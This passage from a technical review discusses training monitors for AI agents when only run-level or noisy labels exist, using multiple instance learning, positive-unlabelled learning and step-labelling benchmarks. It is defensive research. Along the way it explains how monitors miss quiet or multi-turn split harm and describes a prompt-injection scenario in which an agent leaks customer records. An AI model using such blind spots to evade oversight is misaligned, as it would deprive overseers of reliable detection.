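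*Improve multi instance neural networks through feature selection* cites a proof by Auer and colleagues that learning even those simple range rules becomes NP-hard if the windows in a bag can depend on each other in any way, so an efficient method that handles every such case is unlikely to exist. Real data is usually easier to learn from. *Multiple-Instance Learning from Distributions* proves more favourable results under a less restrictive model and finds, on 55 datasets, that ordinary supervised training can rank both single items and bags well. Yao and colleagues also got respectable results from inherited labels. Supervised training seems most likely to work this well for agents if the ordinary work in bad runs also appears regularly in good ones.

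The evidence on long runs is mixed. Carbonneau and colleagues cite a theoretical analysis in which the number of items per bag has only a mild effect. In *Training image classifiers using Semi-Weak Label Data*, Zhang, Shah and Raj (2021) say that labels recording only presence or absence work poorly as bags grow. They added the number of items of each class to the labels for bags of 2 to 32 small pictures, and report results comparable to training with a label on every picture. Such labels are quick to produce because people can count objects in a picture at a glance. To count the harmful windows in an agent's run, however, a labeler must first find them, and marking each one then takes little extra work.

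### Infected computers in web-proxy logs

Pevný and Somol (2017), in *Discriminative models for multi-instance problems with tree-structure*, used multiple instance learning at a very large scale to look for infected computers in the logs of web proxies, which relay and record a company's web requests. Even an experienced analyst often can't tell whether malware or a person made a particular request, since malware may contact Google just to check that the connection works. Pevný and Somol therefore labelled the computer instead of the request.

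Each bag contains every request one computer made in five minutes, grouped by server into smaller bags. A layer of 40 artificial neurons first processes each request, using 36 simple statistics such as the length of the address, the frequency of vowels in it and the port number, but nothing from the server's name. The network pools the results for each server into one list of numbers, processes that list, pools again over all servers and computes a score for the computer. Because it pools lists of numbers rather than finished scores, it can respond to combinations, such as an unusual number of advertising servers.

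The data came from 500 large networks. The training set covered 850 million requests and about 20 million computers, 172,013 of them infected. The test set came from a single day in March 2016, about a month after the last training data, and covered 3 million computers, 3,000 of them infected.

Pevný and Somol compared three network designs, each with maximum and with mean pooling. The simpler networks with maximum pooling did very well on the training data but considerably worse on the test data. Pevný and Somol think these networks memorised requests typical of particular malware that had gone out of circulation a month later. Simple networks with mean pooling, trained with a heavy penalty for false alarms, were among the best, and their performance dropped much less between training and test data. Maximum pooling trained about six times faster. Pevný and Somol call the precision very high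 but present it as curves without a summary number.

To see what the network had learned about single servers, they looked at the requests that most strongly activated each neuron before the first pooling. Some neurons responded to data smuggled out inside long web addresses, others to encrypted connections to bare IP addresses, to machine-generated names on hosting sites, or to an infected copy of a file-compression program. Nobody had labelled these patterns. Each would be a poor detector by itself, and the network gets its accuracy by combining them.

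Pevný and Somol also explain the network's verdicts by removing the server whose traffic contributes most to the score, then the next, until the computer counts as clean. In the one example they print, the list of removed servers consists of a podcast site that attackers had hacked to spread malware, a podcast feed, and servers belonging to YouTube and Wikimedia. They note that known malware had contacted the last three, but millions of healthy computers contact them too. They do not measure how often such explanations are right.

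The search relies on malware adding requests without changing the user's own. But an agent's steps depend on each other, so deleting a harmful window from the record leaves later windows that make no sense without it. A monitor's score for the edited run may therefore mean little.

The labels were also derived from information about individual requests. An existing Cisco security product marked a computer as infected in a given five-minute window if the computer had made at least one request already known to come from malware. The experiment therefore shows that a neural network can learn when the location of known harm is hidden from it, but not that human verdicts on whole computers would have worked as well. Pevný and Somol admit that quite a lot of infected computers were probably labelled clean.

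In a follow-up, *Nested Multiple Instance Learning in Modelling of HTTP network traffic*, Pevný and Dědič (2020) compared the two kinds of label directly. They trained one model on labels for five-minute windows and a similar one on labels for single requests, using traffic from October 2017, and tested both on a day in November. They pooled with both the mean and the maximum, so that the models could detect either a shift in the overall mix of servers or a single distinctive contact. When results were counted per computer, both models kept precision above 95% at similar detection rates, with the five-minute model slightly ahead. Two older methods stayed below 50%. The coarse labels worked about as well as the fine ones here, though a five-minute slice of browsing is a much smaller bag than a 17-hour run.

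### When a "clean" run contains harm

The standard assumption requires every window in a good run to be benign. Suppose reviewers label 40 bad runs as good, as in the worked example, because the harm in each is a quiet upload they don't notice. When the monitor scores one of these uploads above the rest of its run, maximum pooling applies the run's whole correction to that upload and lowers its score, so training suppresses the monitor's newly learned ability to detect such uploads.

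Carbonneau and colleagues find that methods averaging over a bag tolerate such errors better, because one window has little effect on the average. Averaging also weakens the signal from the harmful windows in correctly labelled bad runs. They also describe calling a run bad only if several windows look harmful, but this would miss a theft that takes a single request.

Pevný and Dědič simulated the problem by splitting the malicious server names into five groups, relabelling one group's traffic as benign in the training data, and testing the resulting model on that group. They repeated this for each group and did the same with families of malware. Both models lost accuracy, and the one trained on five-minute labels was less robust than the one trained on single requests. They could not explain the difference but suspect that the five-minute model had too few training examples. Their earlier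 finding that coarse labels work almost as well as fine ones may therefore depend on having a good list of known malware.

### Right about the run, wrong about the window

A monitor can classify every run correctly and still miss most of the harmful windows, even if it does not recognise bad runs by their tasks or file names. In the worked example, a monitor that flags one harmful window in each bad run and nothing else would classify every run correctly but find only 20% of the harmful windows.

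A classifier can also judge most items (windows) correctly and still misjudge bags (runs). Carbonneau and colleagues describe one that mislabels about 1% of the items in every clean bag and therefore gets every clean bag wrong. They conclude from earlier comparisons that the best method for judging bags is rarely the best for judging items. To evaluate how well a method judges items, they recommend counting errors item by item in clean bags and using bag-level accuracy only for harmful bags. In their own experiments, methods that assign a label to each item did best at finding harmful items.

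In *INSIGHT*, Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald (2025) measured the gap between step labels and whole-run labels on a robot arm in a toy kitchen. A second model, much smaller than the arm's control model, used the control model's uncertainty at each step to determine whether the robot should ask a person for help. They trained one version of the smaller model on an expert's judgments of whether each action made progress, and another on whether the whole attempt succeeded. The whole-attempt version used log-sum-exp pooling with λ = 6. The first dataset had 160 attempts at four tasks.

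| Trained on | Tested on | Precision | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| step labels | steps | 80.0% | 78.4% |
| outcomes of attempts | steps | 85.3% | 18.5% |
| step labels | attempts | 64.2% | 95.7% |
| outcomes of attempts | attempts | 84.9% | 73.3% |

The two versions perform about equally well on whole attempts, since one misses less and the other raises fewer false alarms. But the version trained on outcomes misses more than four-fifths of the steps where the robot needed help. A developer with only outcome labels for testing would not have known this. When Karli and colleagues moved objects around and introduced unfamiliar ones, the detection rate on steps fell to 42.7% for the version trained on step labels and 9.6% for the version trained on outcomes.

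In failed attempts, the version trained on step labels asked for help about seven times on average, first at around step 5.6. The version trained on whole-run labels asked 1.6 times, first at around step 7.9. The standard assumption requires only one request per failed attempt, so training does little to teach the model to find the other steps where it needs help. If a monitor only has to stop an agent once, an alarm two steps late may be tolerable when the harm builds up slowly, but not when the first harmful step sends out passwords.

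The outcome-trained model had probably learned more than this result suggests. Its high precision and low detection rate suggest that its cut-off was too strict for single steps, and a lower one might have caught many more of the steps where the robot needed help. AUROC would settle this, but Karli and colleagues do not report it. Their two models also differed in size. On the other hand, finding the harmful parts of a run from run labels is harder with agents, because a struggling robot needs help at many steps, whereas an agent may do harm in 5% of a bad run's windows or fewer.

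### Harm that no single window contains

Multiple instance learning has no correct answer for cases like the split authentication token, where every window of a bad run can look harmless in isolation. Carbonneau and colleagues compare such cases to recognizing a beach in a photograph, which requires both sand and water. *Reassembling Distributed Risk* (2026) builds examples of this for agents by splitting a harmful goal, such as deleting the administrator's files, into innocent-looking requests over several turns. A monitor trained with maximum pooling would have to score one of these requests as harmful, and would then raise false alarms whenever an honest user made the same request.

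One option is to have the monitor read the whole run. *BraveGuard* (2026) trains language models on complete records of agents that operate a computer, with one label per run, because an action's safety can depend on earlier and later steps. The training labels include a short rationale that names the commands or dependencies behind the verdict. This avoids pooling, but locating the harm then depends on the rationale being right, and the model must be able to read the whole run at once.

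### Labels that depend only on how the run ended

So far, the person or system labeling a run could see all of it. But a developer may know only the final state, such as whether a server still worked afterwards. Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, proves a limit on what anyone can learn about early steps from such outcomes.

Let Δ² measure how differently a good and a bad version of some step leave the system (formally, the χ²-divergence between the two distributions of states). Every later step blurs the difference, because systems that started out different can end up in the same state. Suppose each step preserves at most a share η of it. After *k* more steps, at most η^*k* Δ² is left, and telling the two versions apart with a total error of ε takes at least

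*n* ≥ (1 − ε)² / (η^*k* Δ²)

runs. With a fixed number of runs, the outcome can therefore reveal something only about steps within roughly ln(*n*Δ²) / ln(1/η) of the end. Emadi calls this the critical horizon. With η = 0.9, Δ² = 0.1 and a million runs, it is about 110 steps. With η = 0.7, it is 32. The 1,000 runs of the worked example would give 44 and 13.

Doubling the number of runs adds fewer than seven steps at η = 0.9, and repeating one task from the same starting point helps even less. If the outcomes of the repeats have a correlation of ρ, any number of repeats is equivalent to at most 1/ρ independent runs, or ten when ρ = 0.1.

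This limit does not affect much of the harm agents cause. A leaked password stays leaked whatever the agent does next, so if the label records the leak, later steps do not blur it. In Emadi's terms, η is then 1 and the theorem does not apply. The limit does matter when labels record outcomes that later steps can cause, repair or hide, such as "the build was broken at the end" or "the customer complained". Emadi also cites a result by Jia and colleagues (2025) that outcome labels and step labels are roughly equivalent in many standard settings, but argues that long chains of blurring steps fall outside those settings.

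Emadi proposes checking the run at intermediate points, because each check restarts the step count. If all steps blur equally, even spacing is best. With a horizon of 44 steps, a run of 100 would need two intermediate checks, for instance after steps 33 and 67.

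## Correcting for mislabelled windows during training

Multiple instance learning does not use window labels. A developer can instead keep the labels and change the training to allow for errors in them. Every such method assumes something about which labels are wrong, and the assumption is often false for agents that misbehave only occasionally.

### Treating "benign" as "unknown"

If reviewers never label a benign window "harmful", then every window labelled "harmful" is harmful, but a window labelled "benign" may contain harm they missed. Positive-unlabelled learning therefore treats the "benign" windows as unlabelled and trains on them alongside the known harmful ones.

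Elkan and Noto (2008) proposed a simple correction. They assumed that every harmful window has the same chance *c* of being labelled harmful, whatever it contains. In the worked example, reviewers find 60% of the harmful windows, so *c* is 0.6. As described earlier, a classifier trained on such labels learns *q* = *cp*, so the developer divides its score by *c* to recover the true probability *p*. Similarly, 300 known harmful windows imply a total of 300/0.6 = 500. Dividing every score by the same number doesn't change the ranking, so the method helps only with setting a cut-off or estimating how many windows are harmful.

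The developer usually has to estimate *c*, the fraction of harmful windows that are labelled. Elkan and Noto suggested averaging the classifier's scores over labelled harmful windows held out of training. This average is close to *c* if harm is unmistakable, because *p*, the probability that a window is harmful, is then 1 for these windows. However, rare harm is seldom unmistakable. Suppose that all 500 harmful windows and 1% of the benign ones (995 windows) contain an upload to an unfamiliar server. If nothing else distinguishes these windows, *p* is 33% for each and the classifier scores each at 0.2. The estimate of *c* is then 0.2 instead of 0.6, and dividing the scores by it gives all 1,495 windows a 100% probability of being harmful.

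### Counting false alarms without any known benign windows

*Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator* (Kiryo, Niu and colleagues, 2017) describes a training method that accounts for harmful windows that were not labelled as harmful. Suppose a monitor raises an alarm on 240 of the 300 known harmful windows (80%) and on 1,395 of all 100,000 windows. The number of false alarms can be estimated without knowing which alarms are false. If the base rate is 0.5%, 500 windows are harmful, and if the unknown ones resemble the known ones, about 400 of the 500 raise an alarm. The other 995 or so alarms are then false, and the monitor misses about 100 harmful windows.

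Training uses a loss instead of a count. Let M be the average loss on the known harmful windows, K the average loss on the same windows if they count as benign, and U the average loss on all windows if they all count as benign. With base rate π, the estimated total loss is

R = πM + (U − πK).

The part in brackets estimates the loss on benign windows, because subtracting πK cancels the penalty for correct alarms.

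The method needs the base rate, π. If the developer believes the reviewers found all the misbehaviour and sets π to 0.3%, the formula subtracts 240 alarms and counts 1,155 as false, as it would if every "benign" label were correct. If the developer sets π to 1%, the formula subtracts 800 and counts only 595 as false, so training allows too many alarms.

A flexible network can also exploit the formula. If it memorises the 300 known windows and raises no other alarms, it appears to miss nothing and to have 300 − 500 = −200 false alarms. Training rewards the network for this impossible number, although it is really missing 200 harmful windows. Kiryo and colleagues therefore don't let the bracket fall below zero:

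R = πM + max(0, U − πK).

The algorithm checks the bracketed term on each small batch of training data. When the term drops below zero, or below a small tolerance, the algorithm takes a step in the opposite direction, which undoes some of the memorising.

Kiryo and colleagues tried this on handwritten digits, using 100 labelled even digits and 59,900 unlabelled digits. For comparison, they also used ordinary training on 100 even and 50 odd labelled digits. The network had about 500 parameters for each of those 150 labelled digits. Without the limit at zero, the error on test digits eventually rose above that of ordinary training, but with the limit it ended lower than both.

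About half of those digits were even, but the check becomes less reliable as harm gets rarer. At a base rate of 0.5%, a batch of 500 windows contains 2.5 harmful ones on average. Just over half of such batches contain two or fewer, and in those even a perfect monitor would appear to have a negative number of false alarms. Larger batches or a higher tolerance would make these mistaken reversals less frequent.

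### Reviewers who find mainly conspicuous harm

Both methods assume that the harm reviewers miss looks like the harm they find. Suppose that 300 of the 500 harmful windows are conspicuous and 200 are quiet, and that reviewers find 90% of the conspicuous ones (270) but only 15% of the quiet ones (30), which is still 60% overall. Dividing every score by 0.6 cannot fix the ranking errors that these labels cause. A quiet window with a 90% chance of being harmful still gets a score of only 22.5% after the correction.

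The formula for the total loss goes wrong in the same way. Monitor A raises an alarm only on the 300 conspicuous windows, so it makes 200 errors. Monitor B catches all 500 harmful windows and raises 100 false alarms, so it makes 100 errors. The table shows how many errors each method counts.

| What reviewers miss | Monitor | True errors | Reviewers' labels taken as correct | Corrected | Corrected, with the limit at zero |
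|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% at random | A | 200 | 240 | 200 | 200 |
| 40% at random | B | 100 | 300 | 100 | 100 |
| mostly quiet harm | A | 200 | 60 | −100 | 50 |
| mostly quiet harm | B | 100 | 300 | 100 | 100 |

When the misses are random, the correction rightly changes the developer's choice from A to B. When the misses are mostly quiet, the developer chooses A under every method. The limit at zero still helps somewhat, because with it B would win if it raised fewer than 50 false alarms, whereas B would lose even if it were perfect if the reviewers' labels were taken as correct.

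Zavitsanos and Paliouras (2026), in *Focused PU learning from imbalanced data*, prove how large this error is before the limit at zero:

bias = π × Cov(*e*(*x*)/*c*, ℓ₊ − ℓ₋).

Here *e*(*x*) is the chance that reviewers find a harmful window with features *x*, ℓ₊ and ℓ₋ are the losses if that window counts as harmful or benign, and the covariance is taken over all harmful windows. The bias is zero if reviewers find every kind of harm equally often. For monitor A, the bias is 0.005 × (−0.6) = −0.003, or −300 errors per 100,000 windows, so the estimate is −100 errors when the true number is 200. The bias comes from how the known windows were chosen, so changing the loss function does not remove its cause.

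Some methods also try to estimate *e*(*x*), but Zavitsanos and Paliouras point out that this requires extra assumptions. Suppose 13.5% of a certain kind of upload are labelled "harmful". Perhaps 90% of these uploads are thefts and reviewers find 15% of the thefts, or perhaps 22.5% are thefts and reviewers find 60% of them. Both cases give the same 13.5%, so the developer can't tell which is true by collecting more uploads.

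### How well this works when positives are rare

Zavitsanos and Paliouras compared methods on 14 datasets in which 1% to 14% of items were positive. They hid a random subset of the positive labels and trained on the rest. Most of the methods below use XGBoost, a classifier built from decision trees. The figures are average area under the precision-recall curve (AUCPR).

| Method | 25% of positives labelled | 50% labelled | 75% labelled |
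|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, unlabelled items treated as negative | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.42 |
| XGBoost, non-negative loss | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| XGBoost, focused loss | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Random forest adapted to unlabelled data | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Neural network, non-negative loss | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.13 |

XGBoost trained on fully correct labels reached 0.65, so the best corrections recovered most of the performance lost to missing labels. The neural network did badly even with the non-negative loss, reaching an AUROC of only about 0.55, so a method that works on digits may not work when positives are rare.

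When only half of the positives were labelled and XGBoost treated unlabelled items as negative, its AUROC was 0.60, compared with 0.90 with correct labels. Missing positive labels at random does not change the ideal ranking, so the theory alone does not predict such a drop. Scarce data probably explains part of it. The datasets have between 540 and 5,000 items, and one contains only 16 positives before any labels are hidden.

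The focused loss, which is the paper's own proposal, multiplies the usual loss on a known positive by (1 − *p*)³, where *p* is now the classifier's score. A positive that scores 0.9 has its loss multiplied by 0.001, and one that scores 0.1 by 0.73, so training concentrates on positives that are hard to recognise. This is suitable when reviewers never label harmless work "harmful". With inherited labels, training would concentrate on ordinary work labelled "harmful".

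Zavitsanos and Paliouras also simulated selective reviewers by making positives that resemble negatives more likely to lose their labels. They present those results only as evidence of robustness in practice, because their formula shows that the method remains biased.

### Treating the time around an alert as unknown

When windows inherit their run's label, only the labels from good runs are reliable. The developer can still use positive-unlabelled learning by swapping the roles, with windows from good runs as the known benign examples and all windows from bad runs as the unlabelled pool.

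*Progressing from Anomaly Detection to Automated Log Labeling* (Wittkopp, Acker and Kao, 2023) describes LogLAB, a method for labelling computer logs. An alert shows roughly when something failed but not which log lines record the failure, so LogLAB treats every line within a certain time of the failure as unknown and all other lines as normal. A neural network gives each line a score *s*. Training minimises *s*² for a normal line and *k*²/*s* for an unknown one, where *k* is the share of all lines treated as normal.

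A line that appears in both groups gets pulled both ways. If one kind of line occurs *m* times among the normal lines and *u* times among the unknown ones, and the network can score each kind separately, the total loss is smallest at

*s* = (*uk*²/2*m*)^(1/3).

Ordinary lines appear throughout the records, so their scores stay low. If a kind of line appears only near failures, training keeps raising its score because there are no examples elsewhere to lower it.

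Wittkopp and colleagues tested LogLAB on logs from three supercomputers. They marked the lines within 1, 5 or 15 seconds of each fault as unknown, and they report F1, the harmonic mean of precision and detection rate. The table compares LogLAB with a decision tree trained on the same labels, for the 1-second and 15-second windows.

| Log | Share of unknown lines that record faults | F1, LogLAB | F1, decision tree |
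|---|---|---|---|
| BGL | 89% → 74% | 0.998 → 0.990 | 0.997 → 0.975 |
| Spirit | 76% → 23% | 1.000 → 0.983 | 0.997 → 0.491 |
| Thunderbird | 16% → 8% | 1.000 → 1.000 | 0.324 → 0.134 |

At 15 seconds, 92% of the unknown lines in the Thunderbird log are normal, which is close to the worked example, where 95% of the windows in bad runs are benign. LogLAB still identified the faults almost perfectly.

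But these faults are much easier to isolate than an agent's misbehaviour. In the Thunderbird log, 99.9% of them share one message template, and only three templates occur in both normal and faulty lines. An agent that steals a file may use the same upload command that appears in a thousand honest runs, and training with LogLAB's loss would give that command a low score. The test was also designed to place every fault inside an unknown period. But in the earlier recurring-job example, the alert would come an hour after the harmful edit, so the edit would count as "normal" and training would lower its score.

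### Correcting the loss with known flip rates

Natarajan and colleagues (2013) allow for errors in both directions if the developer knows the flip rates r₊ and r₋. They replace the loss on each window with a combination of ℓ₊ and ℓ₋:

- for a window labelled "harmful", ((1 − r₋)ℓ₊ − r₊ℓ₋) / (1 − r₊ − r₋)
- for a window labelled "benign", ((1 − r₊)ℓ₋ − r₋ℓ₊) / (1 − r₊ − r₋)

For a truly harmful window, averaging the two losses with weights 1 − r₊ and r₊ cancels the ℓ₋ terms and leaves exactly ℓ₊. For a truly benign window, the corresponding average cancels the ℓ₊ terms and leaves exactly ℓ₋. So on average, training proceeds as if all labels were correct.

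With the reviewers' labels, r₊ is 0.4 and r₋ is 0, so the loss on windows labelled "benign" stays the same. If all the harmful windows look alike, the 300 known ones contribute 500ℓ₊ − 200ℓ₋ in total. The first term covers all 500 harmful windows, and the second cancels the penalty on the 200 hidden ones. Kiryo and colleagues start from the same correction before they add the limit at zero, and a flexible network can exploit it in the same way.

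With inherited labels, r₊ is 0 and r₋ is 9.55%. Each of the 10,000 windows from bad runs keeps its loss of ℓ₊, and each of the 90,000 windows from good runs contributes 1.106ℓ₋ − 0.106ℓ₊. The negative terms subtract a total of 9,500ℓ₊, which cancels the loss from the false "harmful" labels and leaves 500ℓ₊ for the 500 windows that are truly harmful. Because 500 is a small difference between two large numbers, a slight error in r₋ changes it a lot. An estimate of 9% leaves the equivalent of 1,099 harmful windows, more than twice the true number, and an estimate of 10% leaves none.

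Knowing r₋ exactly would not be enough either. A classifier that only recognises bad runs and flags every window in them makes 9,500 errors, but the corrected loss gives it an error count of −9,500. A perfect monitor gets a count of zero, so the classifier wrongly ranks as better.

Natarajan and colleagues chose flip rates by cross-validation, testing several values on held-out data with the same kind of labels. This is hard when harm is rare. A held-out tenth of the worked example contains only 30 windows that reviewers labelled "harmful", so a few of them can determine which flip rate appears best.

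Menon and colleagues' method of estimating r₊ from the highest scores is fragile too. In the worked example, the developer might take the 100 highest-scoring windows from held-out data. If all of them are harmful, about 60 carry the label "harmful", give or take five, and the estimate of r₊ is close to 0.4. If only half of them are harmful, about 30 carry the label and the estimate rises to 0.7, which implies 1,000 harmful windows instead of 500.

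An audit gives better estimates, but the sampling limits already described still apply. After auditing 500 windows from bad runs, the estimated amount of harm would still typically be off by about 20%. For the reviewers' labels, narrowing r₊ to between roughly 0.35 and 0.45 would require auditing about 10,000 windows labelled benign.

### Discarding the labels that are hard to fit

Sample selection does not require a mathematical model of the labelling errors. Neural networks tend to learn common patterns first, so a label with a high loss early in training is suspect. Co-teaching, which Bo Han and colleagues introduced in 2018, trains two networks at once. In each batch, each network selects the items on which it has the lowest loss and passes them to the other network for training. The share of discarded items rises over the first passes through the data until it equals the estimated share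 of wrong labels. Exchanging selections is meant to keep each network from reinforcing its own mistakes.

Correctly labelled harmful windows also have a high loss when harm is rare. Suppose reviewers correctly labelled 300 of 100,000 windows "harmful" and missed another 200 harmful ones. If both networks start by giving every window a 0.3% probability of being harmful, matching the share labelled "harmful", the loss is −ln(0.003) = 5.8 on each of the 300 windows and 0.003 on every other window. The true share of wrong labels is 0.2%, so co-teaching would discard the 200 windows with the highest loss. All of them would come from the 300 correctly labelled harmful windows, and the 200 mislabelled windows would stay in the training data.

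The gradual start gives the networks some time to learn, but the 99,700 other windows dominate early training. A discarded window doesn't affect the next update, so its loss tends to stay high and the networks discard it again. Exchanging selections doesn't help, because both networks have a high loss on the same rare windows. The focused loss of Zavitsanos and Paliouras instead gives the most weight to harmful windows with a high loss. A developer choosing between these methods is guessing whether a high loss means a wrong label or unusual harm.

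The labelling rule often determines which labels could be wrong. If reviewers make no false accusations, every "harmful" label is correct, so the developer should keep all 300 and look for errors only among the "benign" ones. If windows inherit their labels from runs, the developer should clean only the bad runs. Keeping the lowest-loss windows in those runs means keeping the highest-scoring ones. This is close to maximum pooling and, like it, tends to select ordinary work early in training.

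Like co-teaching, methods that use decision trees can mistake rare but correct labels for errors. *Network Intrusion Detection Adaptability under Spurious Labels* (Zhao, Di Monda and colleagues, 2026) describes a method by Abrishami and colleagues that sorts network traffic with decision trees and flags the minority label within each final group as suspect. If a group contains 95 legitimate uploads and five thefts, the method flags the thefts even if all the labels are correct. Abrishami and colleagues ask a person to check the uncertain cases, which should prevent some of these errors.

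### Confident learning

Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2021) developed confident learning, the method behind Cleanlab. It sets a separate threshold for each class because some classes are harder to recognise than others. The developer obtains a probability of harm for every window from a classifier that did not train on that window. The threshold for "harmful" is the average probability of harm among windows with that label, and the threshold for "benign" is calculated the same way. A window labelled "benign" counts as a probable error if its probability of harm reaches the "harmful" threshold.

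This method improves on a fixed cut-off when reviewers miss harm at random. If harm is unmistakable, all 500 harmful windows in the worked example score about 0.6, and the threshold is also about 0.6. Estimation errors push some scores above the threshold and others below it, so the method finds about half of the 200 missed windows.

With the selective reviewers, conspicuous harmful windows score about 0.9 and quiet ones about 0.15. The threshold is the average score of the 270 conspicuous and 30 quiet windows labelled "harmful", which is 0.825. Confident learning can therefore find most of the 30 conspicuous windows that reviewers missed, but it leaves the 170 quiet ones they missed labelled "benign". This may be one reason cleaning false-benign labels made so little difference in the benchmark by Yao and colleagues, although that benchmark flipped labels at random.

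### A network intrusion detector that cleans its labels

Few of these methods were designed for anomaly detection. In *Weakly Supervised Anomaly Detection*, Jiang, Hou and colleagues (2023) warn that existing methods for imperfect labels fail when classes are extremely imbalanced and labels are scarce. They list 23 methods for missing labels but only five for wrong ones.

Zhao and colleagues recently tested a way to correct for mislabelled examples in network security. Their detector first learns benign traffic and common attacks, then has to learn three new kinds of attack from ten labelled connections each. They deliberately mislabelled up to half of these connections as another of the new attacks. They then removed the half of each group that looked most doubtful and generated artificial examples to replace them.

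Their preferred cleaning method, Prototype-Margin, averages the numerical descriptions of all connections with the same label. It then recomputes the average from the half closest to it, and repeats this step. Finally, it scores each connection by how much closer it is to its own label's average than to the nearest other label's average, and removes the lower-scoring half.

On one widely used dataset with half of the new labels wrong, cleaning raised a nearest-neighbour classifier's F1 on the new attacks from 35.3% to 87.0%. With correct labels and no cleaning, F1 was 93.4%. Removing the connections with the highest loss helped in some cases, but less than Prototype-Margin did on new attacks. Two general outlier detectors often did worse than no cleaning.

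Cleaning labels that were already correct lowered F1 on new attacks by up to about 20 percentage points with Prototype-Margin and up to about 32 with the other methods. Operators risk this loss because they rarely know how many labels are wrong. Zhao and colleagues prefer removing doubtful examples to relabelling them, citing earlier evidence that removal works better when the error rate is unknown.

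Even the most heavily corrupted groups were easier to clean than inherited labels. About five of the ten connections in each of these groups were correctly labelled, and the errors were split between two other attacks, so the average still mostly reflected the right attack. In the worked example, 95% of the windows with inherited "harmful" labels are ordinary work, so their average mostly reflects ordinary work. The test also exchanged labels only between kinds of attack, so it shows that cleaning can help a detector tell attacks apart, but not whether it helps when harm is labelled "benign".

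### Soft labels

A soft label replaces "harmful" or "benign" with a probability. The logarithmic loss that multiple instance learning applies to whole runs also works with soft labels, and it is lowest when the classifier's output equals the soft label.

If 5% of the windows from bad runs are harmful, labelling every window from those runs 0.05 instead of 1 does not fix the problem of windows inheriting their run's label. The change only multiplies the ideal scores by 0.05, which leaves their ranking unchanged. A classifier that recognises bad runs still fits the new labels perfectly.

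Label smoothing, a common training setting that moves every label towards 0.5, is riskier when harm is rare. At a typical strength of 0.1, each "benign" label changes from 0 to 0.05. Over the 99,700 windows that reviewers labelled "benign", this adds the equivalent of 4,985 harmful windows, compared with 285 from the 300 known harmful windows.

Soft labels can improve the ranking only if they differ between windows for a good reason. Elkan and Noto's approach provides one such label. It includes every unlabelled window twice, as harmful with weight *w* and as benign with weight 1 − *w*, where

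*w* = (1 − *c*)*p* / (1 − *cp*).

An unlabelled window with a *p* of 0.8 gets a weight of 0.62 when *c* is 0.6. But the weight depends on the same scores and the same *c* as before, so quiet harm again gets too little weight. An expert's doubts about a particular window add information to the original labels, as long as the expert looked at more than the first reviewers did.

| Method | What it assumes | Does intermittent misbehaviour by agents fit? |
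|---|---|---|
| Scaling scores by *c* | Reviewers find every kind of harm equally often, and *c* is known | Rarely, because reviewers tend to miss quiet harm |
| Non-negative loss | Known harm resembles missed harm, and the base rate is known | Rarely, and the base rate usually requires an audit |
| Unknown time around alerts | Harm falls inside the marked time and looks different from work outside it | Only for distinctive harm that triggers an alert quickly |
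| Loss correction | Flip rates are known, and errors do not depend on content | Not with inherited labels, and rarely with reviewers' labels |
| Small-loss selection | Correct labels are easier to fit than wrong ones | No, because correctly labelled rare harm is also hard to fit |
| Confident learning | Missed harm scores about as high as known harm | Only for harm that resembles known incidents |
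| Soft labels | The probabilities carry information about individual windows | Only if they come from a better source than the original labels |

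## Obtaining labels for single steps

The corrections in the previous section reuse the labels a developer already has, so they can't show which 500 of the 10,000 windows from bad runs contain the harm. Several projects from 2026 get this information by having a language model mark the harmful step, or by generating runs with the harm at a chosen step. Both approaches take far less expert time than reading every run by hand. But "the harmful step" has several reasonable definitions, and harm that a model generates on request may differ from harm that occurs in practice.

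### Marking the step where harm begins

*StepSafe* marks three steps in each unsafe run. The signal is the first step where the risk is visible from the record so far. The boundary is the step that breaks a rule, and the last preventable step is the latest one where stopping the agent still prevents the harm. Suppose an agent reads a web page with a hidden instruction at step 12 (the signal), copies customer records into a folder it has no permission to use at step 20 (the boundary), and makes the folder public at step 25 (the last preventable step).

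A monitor would be right to intervene at any of the 14 steps from 12 to 25, although most of them may be ordinary work. "Intervene here" therefore doesn't mean "this step is harmful", and applying it to isolated windows would create false-harmful labels again. StepSafe's monitor reads the earlier steps along with the proposed action, so it can learn why an ordinary-looking step 15 calls for caution. Its training reward also changes over the course of the agent's run. Before the signal, only letting the agent continue earns a positive reward. Between the signal and the boundary, asking a clarifying question earns 1 and stopping the agent earns 0.5. At the last preventable step, only stopping the agent earns a positive reward.

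GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, annotated the training runs. *StepSafe* also marks the last preventable step in its test runs. As evidence that these marks are accurate, it reports a correlation of 0.982 between two scores for monitors, only one of which requires the intervention to come in time. This evidence is weak because both scores count the same false alarms and penalise a monitor that never intervenes, so they would agree closely even if many marks were a few steps off.

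*DreamGuard* adds human review to its search for the earliest action that would cause concrete harm. An action that merely looks sensitive doesn't count. GPT-5.1 suggests the labels, two people review them independently, and a final decision settles any disagreement. One of its four benchmarks, SafetyDrift, already had labels for steps, which the project kept and audited. The reviewers agreed as follows:

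| Benchmark | Same step | Same step or one apart | Labels changed by the final decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyDrift | 96.3% | 100.0% | 1.9% |
| AgentDojo | 88.1% | 95.1% | 4.8% |
| Agent Security Bench | 84.9% | 92.3% | 6.7% |
| ASSE-Security | 79.6% | 89.6% | 8.9% |

*SafetyDrift* probably has the best agreement between reviewers because most of its labels follow fixed rules about tools and files, which reviewers can apply consistently. *DreamGuard* also reports Cohen's kappa, with values from 0.84 to 0.98 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. But these values measure agreement only on whether a run contains a hazardous step, which is easier to agree on than where the step occurs.

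Even the agreement on exact steps may overstate accuracy, because two reviewers who start from the same GPT-5.1 suggestion may both accept a plausible mistake. On ASSE-Security, they still chose different steps in a fifth of the runs. A one-step difference matters there because it can change an intervention from "before the hazard" to "at the hazard".

### Building runs around a known harmful step

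*StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoids searching for the harmful step by choosing it in advance. Its generator, StepGen, picks a source of risk, a kind of failure, a kind of harm and a set of tools. It then plans a task in which a specific action is the first unsafe one, and runs the plan in a simulated environment.

StepGen then keeps everything before the unsafe action and writes two safe continuations. In one, the agent refuses the unsafe action, and in the other it notices the risk and finishes the task another way. StepGen also writes a separate harmless run that uses the same tools. A program checks the format of all four runs, and a language model checks that the chosen step is the first unsafe one and that the scenario is realistic. If either check fails, StepGen discards all four.

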